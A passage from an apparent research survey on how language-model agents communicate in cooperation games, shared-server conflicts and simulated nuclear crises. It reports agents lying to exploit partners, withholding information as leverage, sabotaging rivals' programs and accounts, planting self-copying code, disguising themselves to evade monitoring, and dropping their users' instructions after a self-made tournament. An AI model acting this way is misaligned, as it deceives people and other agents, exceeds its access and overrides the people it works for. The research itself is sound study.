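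One possible reason for the reversal is that when two agents each announce their favourite option, they still haven't settled who will give way, whereas silent agents can fall into a pattern by watching each other. The experiment ran each configuration only ten times, and the results for this game varied widely, so the reversal may not be reliable.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covered 26,880 games with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Messages again changed behaviour without a predictable pattern. When at least one of the two agents was told to be selfish, messages tended to lower cooperation, although the size and direction of the effect depended on the model. The study's Stag Hunt also meets Aumann's condition, but hunting stag is riskier in this version, because a player needs to be two-thirds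 sure that its partner will hunt stag too.

In some of these games, agents could send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning. Their actions depended on the numbers they received, but in single-round games, random numbers from an outside source did not affect their actions. Agents can therefore influence each other through messages that people would struggle to interpret, though this doesn't show that they were deliberately using a code.

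Communication can leave agents worse off even when it raises cooperation. In another experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.4 of each token they contributed, while the group gained 0.6. Players could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three away from the target.

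When agents could send messages, they contributed 71% of the available tokens, up from 48%, but their average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Higher contributions should have increased payoffs in this game, so the loss must have come from agents punishing each other more. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Messages no longer did net damage when the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead. Each contributor then got its whole token back, so it lost nothing by contributing. With messages, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and average payoffs rose from 457.9 to 480. Talk can also lead to too much cooperation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes groups without any deceptive agent that earned less when they could talk, because they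 cleaned a shared resource more than it needed and left apples unharvested.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In these games, a player can gain something by refusing to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue, and divided 100 pieces of information among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces.

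Agents could request and send information freely. Senders kept copies of what they sent, and a public directory listed who held what. The best policy was to ask for everything needed, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

The language models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the program's total, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, general ability did not predict performance.

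Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it knew how to ask for information and finish its tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the group reached 15%. This comparison is imperfect because the number of requests may have been a problem in itself. The group of o3-mini agents fell from 50% to 17% when requests became automatic.

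The agents' private notes are further evidence that some of them withheld information deliberately. o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its notes, and in one it wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such reasoning. The environment had no trading, and an o3 agent gained nothing for the group by withholding information.

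Three short instructions spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Giving the sender a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece of information it shared nearly tripled o3's output.

The experiment shows that agents can bargain like rivals even when they have a free channel, a common goal and nothing to fear from each other. Neither missing information nor an inability to make binding promises explains that failure. The experiment doesn't show that communication does harm, because it had no version without communication for comparison. Agents could complete hardly any tasks without exchanging information.

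### Software teams and a flooded queue

Anthropic tested larger groups on work closer to what companies want from agents. It gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a shared forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version.

Agents running older models worked on the same files but often failed to combine their work. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly by avoiding files that their teammates were editing. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and merged most of their work.

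Every team had a forum, so the differences between teams came from the models. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. The teams failed to coordinate, which communication should easily fix in theory, but agents still have to read the forum, divide up the work and adjust to what others are doing.

Communication may have been more useful for a task that agents could do separately. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the team generated about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts that the independent agents had searched, the team and the independent agents found about as many vulnerabilities for the same amount of text.

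Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures and no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate, so communication may not have caused the defection, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

The paper attributes the result to the agents' similarity. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their copies of the code the same name. Some theorists think copies of one model have a reason to cooperate because they are likely to choose the same action, but these agents matched each other's choices and still defected.

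Agents can also do badly without a channel. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often if the others did, and together they made the queue almost useless.

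A forum might have let these agents agree on a limit, as the fishing agents often did. Anthropic suggests this remedy but says it would depend on the agents' instructions, motives and willingness to collaborate. It does not report running the same queue with a forum.

### From games to real tasks

In most of these games, a player can defect to earn more at another's expense, but it can't attack the other player directly, such as by locking its account or deleting its files. Only the game with punishment allowed direct attacks, and losses there were heavier when agents could exchange messages. The games also state every payoff in the prompt. An agent on a real server has to work out what its rival wants, so it could learn much more from a message than a player who already has the payoff table.

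Experiments with small models may overstate how much communication increases cooperation. Much of the improvement that Lorè and colleagues measured came from models that stopped alternating, a habit that more capable models may not have. Communication also has less room to help a model that already cooperates. GPT-5.2, for example, usually began by cooperating with people whether or not it could chat. But o3's poor results suggest that more capable models won't necessarily cooperate.

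Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested the same four small models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they removed the randomness from the models' answers, Falcon and Gemma played steadily without messages under every framing. With messages, both models stayed steady under five framings but became erratic when the prompt described the players as friends.

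Message length also mattered. In networks of 50 agents, full sentences either made play steadier or had no clear effect. In one type of network, one-word messages made Qwen and Gemma play less steadily than they did without messages, although a single word had been enough for the four agents in the stag hunt. A word such as "stag" names an action that everyone can take together, but an agent in these networks had to send the same word to all its neighbours, even if it planned to treat them differently.

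Most of the experiments also paired copies of the same model, while agents that meet in markets and on networks will often come from different developers. In the Stag Hunt pilot without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, but groups with two pairs from the same family cooperated about half the time. If that difference holds generally, tests on copies may understate how much unrelated agents need communication to cooperate.

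## Whether AI agents' messages can be believed

Two agents that have agreed to a truce can still come into conflict by accident. If one overwrites the other's files by mistake, the victim sees only the damage. An explanation might prevent retaliation, but an agent that overwrote the files on purpose would offer the same one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested how language models use messages in this situation, and what happens when some of the models lie.

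In one experiment, pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt put the chance of another round at 70% each time, so the agents didn't know when the game would end. A program reversed each choice with 10% probability, and partners saw only the resulting action. In the version with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing, and its partner read it before the next round.

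All the agents were copies of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but they had different private roles. Neutral agents simply pursued their own payoff. Benevolent agents were told in the prompt to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive. Deceptive agents were told that they cared more about their own payoff and could consider misleading their partner. Each pairing of roles played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

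### How a message stopped the retaliation

In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The defection was deliberate, but its partner couldn't distinguish it from one of the random reversals. The agents then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished an earlier defection. By round 20 each had decided the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end.

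Two agents that copy each other's last move can get stuck retaliating after a single defection. If A defects once, B defects in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection while B cooperates, and they keep alternating. If an error makes both defect in the same round, each copies the other's defection, and both keep defecting until another error interrupts them.

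In a game that let agents exchange messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One admitted that it was defecting but said it hoped "we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

The full set of games shows the same tendency as these two examples. After a round in which both players defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. If those rates held in every round, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and between four and five with them. Neutral agents were also more forgiving in general when they exchanged messages. Their choices resembled more lenient versions of tit-for-tat, whereas without messages they most resembled harsh versions, such as one that answers each defection with two.

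This trust was justified for neutral agents, which broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds in which they chose to defect and in 75% of those in which they chose to cooperate, so their promises were, if anything, weak evidence that they would defect.

But an agent didn't know its partner's role. If half the promises it received came from neutral agents and half from deceptive ones, about 43% would be false. The agent would have to judge each partner by its record, which takes several rounds and is harder when some defections are accidental.

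Messages don't always help people recover from accidents either. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), 312 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a computer reversed one choice in eight. Some participants had to send a message stating which action they had chosen. Messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% when cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the cooperator, but lowered it from 39% to 28% when the partner gained only one and a half times the cost.

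Arechar and colleagues suggest that "I meant to cooperate" is believable only when cooperating already serves the speaker's interest. Participants lied more often in the game with smaller rewards for cooperation, where errors were too frequent for simple strategies such as the trigger strategy to sustain cooperation.

The AI agents' game was more like the generous one. Given its error rate and chance of another round, an agent facing a trigger strategy can expect a total of about 8.0 points if it uses the same strategy and 7.6 if it always defects, so cooperation was only slightly better. The agents' better recovery doesn't show that messages would help where errors are more common or cooperation is less rewarding.

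### Why liars did badly in pairs and well in groups

In pairs, a deceptive agent gained little by lying. It averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral partner, slightly more than the partner's 1.55 but less than the 2.33 that two neutral agents each averaged. It lost the much larger gains from lasting cooperation because its partner stopped cooperating.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which a role becomes more common when it earns more than average. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages, even though messages gave them a way to lie. Without messages, a population of only deceptive agents was stable in 26% of simulations.

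The opposite happened in a four-player game. In each round, an agent could harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners got nothing. Eight units of waste arrived each round and each cleaner removed four, so an average of two agents had to clean each round to keep waste from building up and reducing the harvest.

The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive or neutral agent played with three benevolent ones.

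| Lone agent | Its payoff in silence | Its payoff with messages | Each benevolent agent in silence | Each benevolent agent with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. Messages raised its payoff by 3.37, while the benevolent agents together lost 2.28, about two-thirds of that gain. The rest of the gain came from a larger harvest, because the other agents cleaned more when they could talk.

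Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the games mainly to who is harmed when an agent punishes a liar. In a pair, an agent can stop cooperating with a liar without hurting anyone else, but in the group, an agent that stops cleaning reduces the harvest for everyone, including the other cleaners. The researchers also suggest that liars escape blame more easily when they address a whole group, because no single listener has to challenge them.

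The deceiver succeeded even though the other agents could detect its lies. The prompt listed what each agent had done in recent rounds, so the others could compare the deceiver's promises with its harvests, but they had no good way to punish the lies. Similarly, a log that exposes a dishonest agent on a shared server may achieve little unless the others can exclude that agent without stopping their own work.

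Reading an agent's private reasoning may not expose its lies. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in deceptive agents' reasoning, and it did no better than chance at separating sincere promises from false ones. A second classifier, trained on the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing text), separated them perfectly. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. The researchers also recorded the activations as the model announced its action, so the second classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive.

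### Does talk amplify an agent's disposition?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's underlying disposition, so that honest agents use it to cooperate and deceptive ones use it to exploit others. The results for pairs fit this conclusion, but those for neutral agents in the cleaning game do not. Without messages, a neutral agent took slightly more from three benevolent agents than a deceptive one did, but with messages it earned less than the benevolent agents. Communication made neutral and deceptive agents behave differently, rather than enlarging a difference that was already visible without it.

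A sentence or two in the prompt also set each agent's disposition in this experiment. The same model played every role, and the prompt repeated the role each time the agent wrote a message. The 84% lie rate therefore shows how one small model behaved after its prompt suggested deception, not how often models lie without such a suggestion.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied larger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) without assigning any of them a deceptive role. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do.

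In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner that switches from cheap to expensive raises its own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2, so this is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In another game, each player's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, so working hard made sense only if everyone else did, as in a Stag Hunt.

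GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the dining game and 15.3% in the effort game. Claude broke none in the effort game but 61.9% in a game where one player had to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. The incentives of the game strongly influenced how often the models broke their announcements, and none of the three was consistently honest or dishonest.

When agents broke their word, they had often planned to. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their word most often, the private plan already included the false announcement in more than 90% of cases. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

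Agents that made untrue announcements weren't always exploiting the others. In all-Llama groups, agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had all kept their word.

Mixing models caused more problems. When one Llama agent dined with four GPT-5.2 agents, its average payoff was 0.82, while theirs was 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. The gap remained after ten rounds. Letting Llama speak last, after hearing all the other announcements, reduced its payoff further.

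In a repeated game where agents announced which dish they would order and then ordered, groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents became more honest but did not learn to cooperate. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoff stayed at 2 throughout.

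An earlier study by the same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), tested nine models in single-round games. The models departed from announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when doing so would hurt the group. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so a model that ignored one was not going back on a promise of its own. Most models' reasoning also usually included no acknowledgment of a broken promise.

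Newer models don't reliably follow friendly words with friendly actions either. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a previous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had gone, let each apologise in up to 30 words, and then had them play again. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but went on defecting even when its partner cooperated.

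In a second experiment, an agent that had exploited the other could offer compensation with its apology, which is in principle a costly signal. These apologies led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral. However, the sacrifice was partly hypothetical, because the compensation changed only the score of the earlier round and the experiment ended after the next choice.

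Together, these experiments suggest that talk gives an agent more ways to pursue whatever aim it has, but that the aim depends on the prompt and the game as well as the model. This conclusion is narrower than the one Tirapongprasert and colleagues draw. A company that certifies a model as honest in one setting can't assume that its messages will be reliable in another.

### Corrupted reports in a Stag Hunt

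A message can also be wrong because something changed it after the agent wrote it. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Be Careful Who You Trust* by testing seven models, including GPT-5.2, in a Stag Hunt. In their main version, five copies of a model played together. Each copy that hunted stag earned 4 if at least three chose stag, and nothing otherwise. Each copy that hunted hare always earned 2.

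The agents chose in turn, and each choice went into a public record with a short reason. The experimenters secretly marked one to four agents as corrupted. When a corrupted agent chose, a program switched its choice from stag to hare or from hare to stag, had the model write a reason for the new choice, and put both in the record. Later agents saw only the altered entry, and the altered choice determined everyone's payoff.

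| Corrupted agents | Success based on original choices | Success based on altered choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column results from the number of corrupted agents, not from a breakdown of trust. With four corrupted agents, a group that unanimously chooses stag ends up with one stag hunter and four hare hunters, so it fails however much the agents trust each other. The agents' original choices, which show how they themselves responded, became less cooperative much more gradually.

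The agents did pay attention to the record. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier players were recorded as choosing stag than when none were. But Liu and colleagues had no comparable five-player games without altered entries, so they can't say how much of the decline in cooperation those entries caused.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of false messages alone. The record correctly stated the actions that would count, and only the reasons were invented, so an agent that read "hare" and expected one fewer stag hunter was correct. To isolate the effect of a lie, an experiment would have to change the reported action but not the action itself. Liu and colleagues leave that test for future work.

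If anything, the agents were too slow to stop hunting stag. With four corrupted players, uncorrupted agents averaged 1.44 points a turn, although they could have guaranteed 2 by always hunting hare. Cooperating is not a sign of success when past play gives good reason to expect that others won't cooperate.

### Detecting lies and sharing private facts

For communication to prevent fights caused by missing information, agents must reject false information and accept true information they didn't expect. Anthropic tested both abilities.

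In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning that any source might be unreliable, but because the scouts' reports overlapped, it could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew who was lying.

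This skill depends on having several witnesses. On a shared server, it could help an agent work out who had deleted a file, because a false account might conflict with the logs or with other agents' reports. It would do much less to help the agent judge how much a rival is willing to lose in a fight, since only the rival can report that.

In the second test, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

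Agents need opposite habits to do well on the two tests. An agent catches the lying scout by discounting the source that disagrees with the rest, but a group finds the better option by listening to a member whose facts contradict the consensus. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more suspicious or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both, but it has to judge when to believe a lone dissenter.

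*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) investigates why groups fail at such tasks. In one example, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency: a hill, a town beyond a tunnel, or a city across a bridge. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes the other two options look better. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold separate facts about a supply truck heading for the tunnel and a fire that has blocked it. The hill is the right choice, but no agent can tell this from its own information.

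Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. When Li and colleagues required each agent to share all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 4% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The models could use the facts once they were shared, but the groups had failed because they agreed on an answer before sharing the important ones.

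Longer discussions did not solve this problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower after 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. A simple procedure worked much better, raising accuracy to between 73% and 80% in the three models tested. Before the group decided, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

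These agents had a common goal and no reason to hide anything, so information can stay private through a long conversation even when nobody lies. Rival agents have this problem and also an incentive to bluff. They may also withhold some information because revealing it can expose a weakness.

Better information can also encourage attacks. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents built industry and armies while sharing an environment that could collapse and eliminate everyone. Agents attacked more often when they could see their neighbours' resources, but more of them survived together and they preserved more of the environment. In this game, the side with the larger army always wins and takes some of the loser's industry, so an agent that sees a weaker neighbour can predict that it will gain industry by attacking.

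In some versions, agents could also declare whom they planned to attack. Some declarations were false even when the prompt had not given permission to lie. Declarations reduced the risk that everyone would be eliminated, but they did not stop the fighting.

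## Whether agents with incompatible goals talk their way out of a fight

The example of two agents fighting over a web service simplifies a real experiment. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to port the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model, watching for four hours each time.

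Unlike the players in most of the games described so far, these agents could attack one another directly, because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. The researchers set up no message board, but the agents could leave text where the others would find it, in ordinary files or in the notes that programmers attach to each code change.

### From sabotage to a settlement

Every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing its work on purpose. At first this was wrong, because each rival was only following its own instructions, but the agents then began to sabotage one another deliberately. They killed one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious code that copied itself. They also used disguises. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would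 leave it alone.

Some agents considered the harm they might do. A Mythos Preview agent noted that revoking the others' access would be very aggressive and might hurt real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent removed the others' access, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and in a truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs reached no settlement within the four hours.

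About 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure describes how the fights ended, not how often the agents avoided one. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these as truces despite the successful attack. It also observed that more capable models can resort to force sooner. An agent that has just locked out its rivals negotiates from a strong position, so it's hard to tell whether the messages or the lockout contributed more to these truces.

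### What the agents wrote

In many of the truces, agents apologised in files or code notes, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". The agents had mistaken conflicting orders for hostility and stopped fighting once they understood the mistake, which is close to what people who think communication prevents conflict would predict.

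The most convincing part of these messages may have been the clean-up that came with them. An agent can apologise without risk or commitment, but removing its own malicious code takes away its defences and makes it easier to attack. The other agents can also check the server to see whether the code has gone.

The truces also suggest that these agents were in a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cared only about installing its own version would gain nothing by calling in a human who might choose another language.

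### A tournament that its losers accepted

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict themselves by agreeing to build the program in all three languages, measure each version's performance, and keep the best one.

In the run that Anthropic describes most fully, the Rust agent proposed an objective test because it expected to win one. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a measure that favoured it. The choice mattered because Rust programs usually run fast, whereas a test of how quickly each version could be built might have favoured Go. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

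This concession is surprising because the loser of a tournament has as little reason to honour the result as the loser of a lottery. If three equally matched agents fight over a prize worth 1 and each loses *c* by fighting, each expects to gain 1/3 − *c*, so a loser should start fighting again unless *c* is at least 1/3. Anthropic calls the tournament a "commitment device", but it mentions nothing that would have forced the losers to comply. They may have thought that more fighting would do a lot of damage, or felt obliged to follow a rule they had accepted. Either way, they behaved as if something besides installing their own version mattered.

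That reduced conflict but did not serve two of the three users. A company might want Go because its engineers know it, even if Rust runs faster. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that agents should not be allowed to decide among themselves whether they have done what a user wanted. It adds that a coordinator with real control could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before work began. The truces in which agents asked for a human avoided this problem because the agents left the choice to people.

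### What caused the truces

The experiment shows how agents reached truces, but not whether communication caused them. Anthropic did not compare runs in which agents could leave messages with runs in which they couldn't. The agents that wrote apologies may have already decided to stop, in which case the apologies didn't cause the truces. A better test would give the same model the same conflicting tasks, with a forum in some runs and no way to exchange text in others.

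Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents could also leave messages, but they mostly failed to make peace, so being able to communicate was not enough by itself. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react, and whether it has the judgement to stop and ask a person when its instructions lead to trouble. Both are guesses about the results, and the experiment did not test them separately.

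The truce rate also can't be applied to ordinary workplaces. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the researchers created the conflict deliberately, gave every agent administrator rights and tested only Claude models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often such fights will start. Anderson warns that they could become more common if training makes agents too eager to finish their tasks, since small mistakes might then cause conflict even where agents are supposed to cooperate.

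### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

Agents did much worse at restraining each other in a simulation that rewarded escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, and announced an intended action, with the option of adding a conditional threat. Each then privately chose its real action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn, so an announcement could affect only later turns, by building or damaging the player's reputation.

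Payne placed the options on a numerical scale that the models couldn't see and counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were less than 50 points apart.

| Model | Action matched announcement | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

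These rates probably overstate the models' honesty in conventional war. The scale puts large military exercises at 40 and a full-scale conventional assault at 80, so a leader who announced exercises and then invaded would count as truthful. The steps near the top of the scale are much larger, so moving up by just one counts as a mismatch.

Claude's announcements became more misleading once the stakes rose. Its actions matched them 84% of the time at the lower levels of the scale. At the middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60% were. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. The size of the steps on the scale may explain some of the mismatches, but not why almost all of them were in the aggressive direction.

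Threats seldom seemed to restrain opponents. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. We can't tell whether the threats helped at all without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, and its opponents learned to discount its statements.

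This had serious consequences in a game with a 20-turn deadline. GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for most of the game. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it announced a series of nuclear strikes and chose to launch them. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to do what it said. The announcement was true, but it came too late for Gemini to see, and Gemini might not have believed it anyway.

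The simulation also let agents explain accidents. At nuclear levels, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, but it could say so in its next public statement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages helped agents stop retaliating after defections that might have been accidental. Payne instead quotes agents planning to exploit their accidents. One Gemini agent decided that its opponent now overestimated its recklessness, and that it could use this to hold on to territory. These quotes are examples and don't show how agents usually responded.

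Believing the other side did not guarantee peace. When Claude played itself, both players rated each other as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but neither went beyond talk of nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the idea that credibility makes a player's intentions clearer, which helps only if those intentions are peaceful.

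No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory option they chose, 45 times, was to return all forces to their original positions. Payne finds this alarming, but the design gave models little reason to concede. Territory generally shifted towards the side that acted more aggressively, one side's gain was the other's loss, and every game had a winner. Models were also warned that backing down would lose allies or encourage rivals and, in one scenario, told that the side that struck first would probably survive.

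Deadlines appear to have made this worse. Twelve of the games had one, and GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation on Payne's scale was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. A player that is behind on the last turn has less reason to hold back, because there are no later turns in which escalation could hurt it. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, some far more threatening, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

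Like the server experiment, Payne's simulation had no version without messages. It shows that announcements and threats often failed to prevent escalation, but not whether the agents would have escalated less without them.

### Alliances and betrayal in a conquest game

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested what happens to an agent that can't talk. They built a game based on Risk, a board game of world conquest. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent and can also send that opponent troops. Players can break the deals they make.

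The players were six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers changed the rules or instructions for one player at a time and compared its results over 162 starting positions.

| Change to one player | Negotiations in which it deceived | Agreements it kept | Games it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Could not negotiate | – | – | 12.3% |
| Told to keep one partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
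| Told to bargain harder | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

A player that couldn't negotiate won 20 of 162 games, compared with 36 for an unmodified player. Talking helped a player win, but this doesn't show that it reduced fighting. The other three players could still talk and ally against the silent one. Each game has only one winner, so any advantage one player gets from talking comes at the others' expense. To measure the effect on conflict, the researchers would have to silence all four players and count the attacks.

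An alliance in this game often redirects fighting toward another player instead of preventing it. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and made alliances with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green, so the peace between Yellow and Blue helped both of them for a while but harmed Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, which pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance and accepted its support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

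Across the games, agents mostly seemed to attack players other than those they negotiated with. Unmodified players scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means no overlap between the two groups. This is consistent with talk protecting one player while redirecting attacks to another. But the score also rises when a player attacks much more often than it negotiates, so it may overstate the separation.

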